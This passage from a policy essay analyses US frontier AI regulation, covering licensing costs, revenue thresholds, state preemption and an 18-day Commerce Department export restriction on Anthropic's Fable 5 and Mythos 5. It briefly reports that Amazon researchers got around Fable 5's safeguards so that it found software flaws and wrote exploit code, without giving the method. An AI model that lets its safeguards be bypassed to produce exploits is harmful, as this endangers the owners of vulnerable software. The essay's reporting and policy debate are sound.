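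His argument about leads helps his case less than he suggests. There is less to gain by sacrificing safety for a temporary lead, but a delay of fixed length also uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. On innovation, he writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", a bold claim given that both companies had many other advantages. A review he cites of research on environmental rules is more cautious, finding that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That would still be a good answer to Vance if AI rules worked the same way.

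His point about security is the most convincing. A US company that releases a dangerous model gives it to foreign attackers as well as American customers, and if it publishes the weights, Chinese developers can build on them. Releasing such a model faster could reduce the US advantage.

### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Lyons argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the costs of approval much more easily than startups can. He recalls that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, and quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's joke that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman is sincere about safety. But a license would reduce the number of companies, and the rest would have to standardize their products to pass the same tests, leaving them fewer ways to compete.

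Fixed costs favor large companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion and 40% if it earns $50 million. The usual solution is a revenue threshold. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill that failed, would have put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $20 million is at most 4% of that revenue.

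A threshold like this removes most of the burden on startups and gives them a small advantage over the companies above it. It also weakens a company's incentive to grow just past the threshold. A developer that earned $495 million and expected to pay $20 million a year once it passed $500 million would gain nothing from its next $20 million in sales. Legislators can soften this effect by adding duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act does. The harder problem is that a small company can build a dangerous model, so raising the threshold trades some safety for more competition.

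Revenue thresholds don't protect small companies that rely on other developers' open-weight models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the bar for approving an open model may be prohibitively high because users can remove its safeguards. The strictest approval rule would leave these companies renting closed models from the largest developers.

That is a real drawback, although a rule covering only the most capable models would leave older and weaker open ones available. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests specifically for open models. Without such tests, they expect frightened officials to ban open models by default. Incumbents would gain more from a ban than from a published standard that open models could meet.

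### One national rule or a federal minimum

Developers sell the same model in every state. If 20 states write their own safety laws, a developer may have to prepare 20 reports and meet 20 deadlines, and the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the country. States also lack the classified information that helps testers judge whether a model could assist with a weapon. These arguments support the White House's call for Congress to preempt state laws.

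The White House has also opposed individual state bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Utah bill written by the Republican Doug Fiefia. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that children might use. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but on February 12 a White House office told the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

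HB 286 weakens the complaint that state laws conflict. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the FRONTIER Act and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's SB 53. Fiefia co-chairs a national group of state lawmakers that tries to coordinate such bills. Companies can usually satisfy laws this similar with one set of documents, so most of the extra cost comes from repeating work. If each of 20 states required $1 million of extra work, a developer that spent $1 billion a year would spend 2% of its budget on it. The $1 million is an invented figure, because nobody seems to have published an estimate for frontier developers. The cost would be much higher if states made incompatible demands, for example if one required a developer to keep users' conversations and another required it to delete them.

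In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, warning that companies would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down. Their concern is strongest if Congress overrides state laws and replaces them with little. A federal minimum, like the one in Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, avoids that problem because states can still pass stricter laws.

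A developer that wants certainty will prefer one rule, and it has a reasonable case if federal testing is strong, because reviewing the same model twice for its ability to help make a nerve agent would add little. The case is much weaker for incident reports, which are easy to copy to another office and are useful to a state attorney general if federal officials do nothing.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

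Ten days after Trump's June 2 order ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed it anyway, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Commerce did not strictly break the order's promise, because it relied on export law instead, but the effect on Anthropic was the same.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the release, the US government, AISI and private organizations had helped test Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

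Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Government officials learned of Amazon's report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products also risked losing service, even if all their staff were American, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

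The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reported these results itself, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and had an obvious interest in them, but the Commerce Department has not published evidence against them.

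#### The legal basis

Commerce based the letter on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Commerce also relied on a regulation about the risk that goods will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

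Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Mayer Brown accepted that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide restriction on every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

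#### How the restriction ended

On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6. Altman had planned an open launch and said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

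The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's tests are right, users gave up 18 days of access and some usefulness to remove an ability that weaker models already offered, and the restriction would fail almost any break-even test.

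### Secret discretion or a public statute

Rinehart concludes that Commerce "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safeguards. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that a frontier model now counts as secure when the government says so. He thinks officials who get power over releases will use it in secret and at their own discretion, and that companies will have less and less room to contest their decisions.

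Others describe the events similarly but want Congress to write a law. In July, the Cato Institute called the system licensing in disguise and "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it points out that an agency acting under a statute has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. It asked Congress for a legal framework limited to significant risks, with checks on the officials who run it. The Foundation for American Innovation said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

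On the left, Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models. But he wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. He warns that under the present system, an administration could secretly give its own party the newest model before an election and deny it to the other. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract, so it would be hard to tell a security decision from retaliation.

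Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argues that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so no model could be released if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would get a low score for added ability. Companies should not set this standard alone, but if a regulator had had a published version, it would have had to explain why June's restriction was necessary.

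Rinehart's reading still raises a serious problem for supporters of a statute. In June, Commerce already had a statute that Congress had passed for other purposes, and the department read it more broadly than before. A new law that only added a power to block models would leave officials free to use the old law whenever it was more convenient, and could increase the government's power without making it more accountable. Conner therefore wants the limits to apply whatever authority officials use, and the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks.

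It also matters which agency tests the models. Tech Policy Press objects that when the NSA tests a model first, an intelligence service learns what the model can do before the public does, which is not the same as a safety review. The NSA might also want to keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it. A law could limit this conflict of interest by giving a civilian agency the final decision and using the NSA only for its expertise.

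Semafor's Reed partly defends the administration, which refused to publish its review framework. He suspects it has little to hide because the review methods are still so immature, and he compares them to aviation in the 1920s (Semafor). That immaturity is a good reason not to write detailed tests into law. But Congress can require written reasons, a deadline and an appeal without specifying how to measure hacking ability.

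Under American constitutional law, courts generally presume that the government may not require permission before publication. If courts treated a model's code or output as speech, a licensing law would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge with clear criteria, quick decisions, prompt court review and a requirement that the government justify each refusal.

Events in June suggest that officials faced with a dangerous model can't be trusted to do nothing. That weakens the case a defender of light touch could make for taking the power away altogether instead. Thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, blamed an earlier White House order against expanding access to Mythos on the administration's failure to prepare an orderly process. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that even Sacks called the cyber risks from Mythos "more on the real side", and they expect opponents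 of regulation to lose some of these arguments in an emergency.

Apart from fairness, they also describe how improvised control could discourage developers from reporting dangers. A developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model has no legal duty to tell the government. If it expects a sudden ban in response, it has a reason to keep quiet, which would leave officials less time to prepare. A legal duty to report would help, but companies are more likely to be candid if they know how the government will respond.
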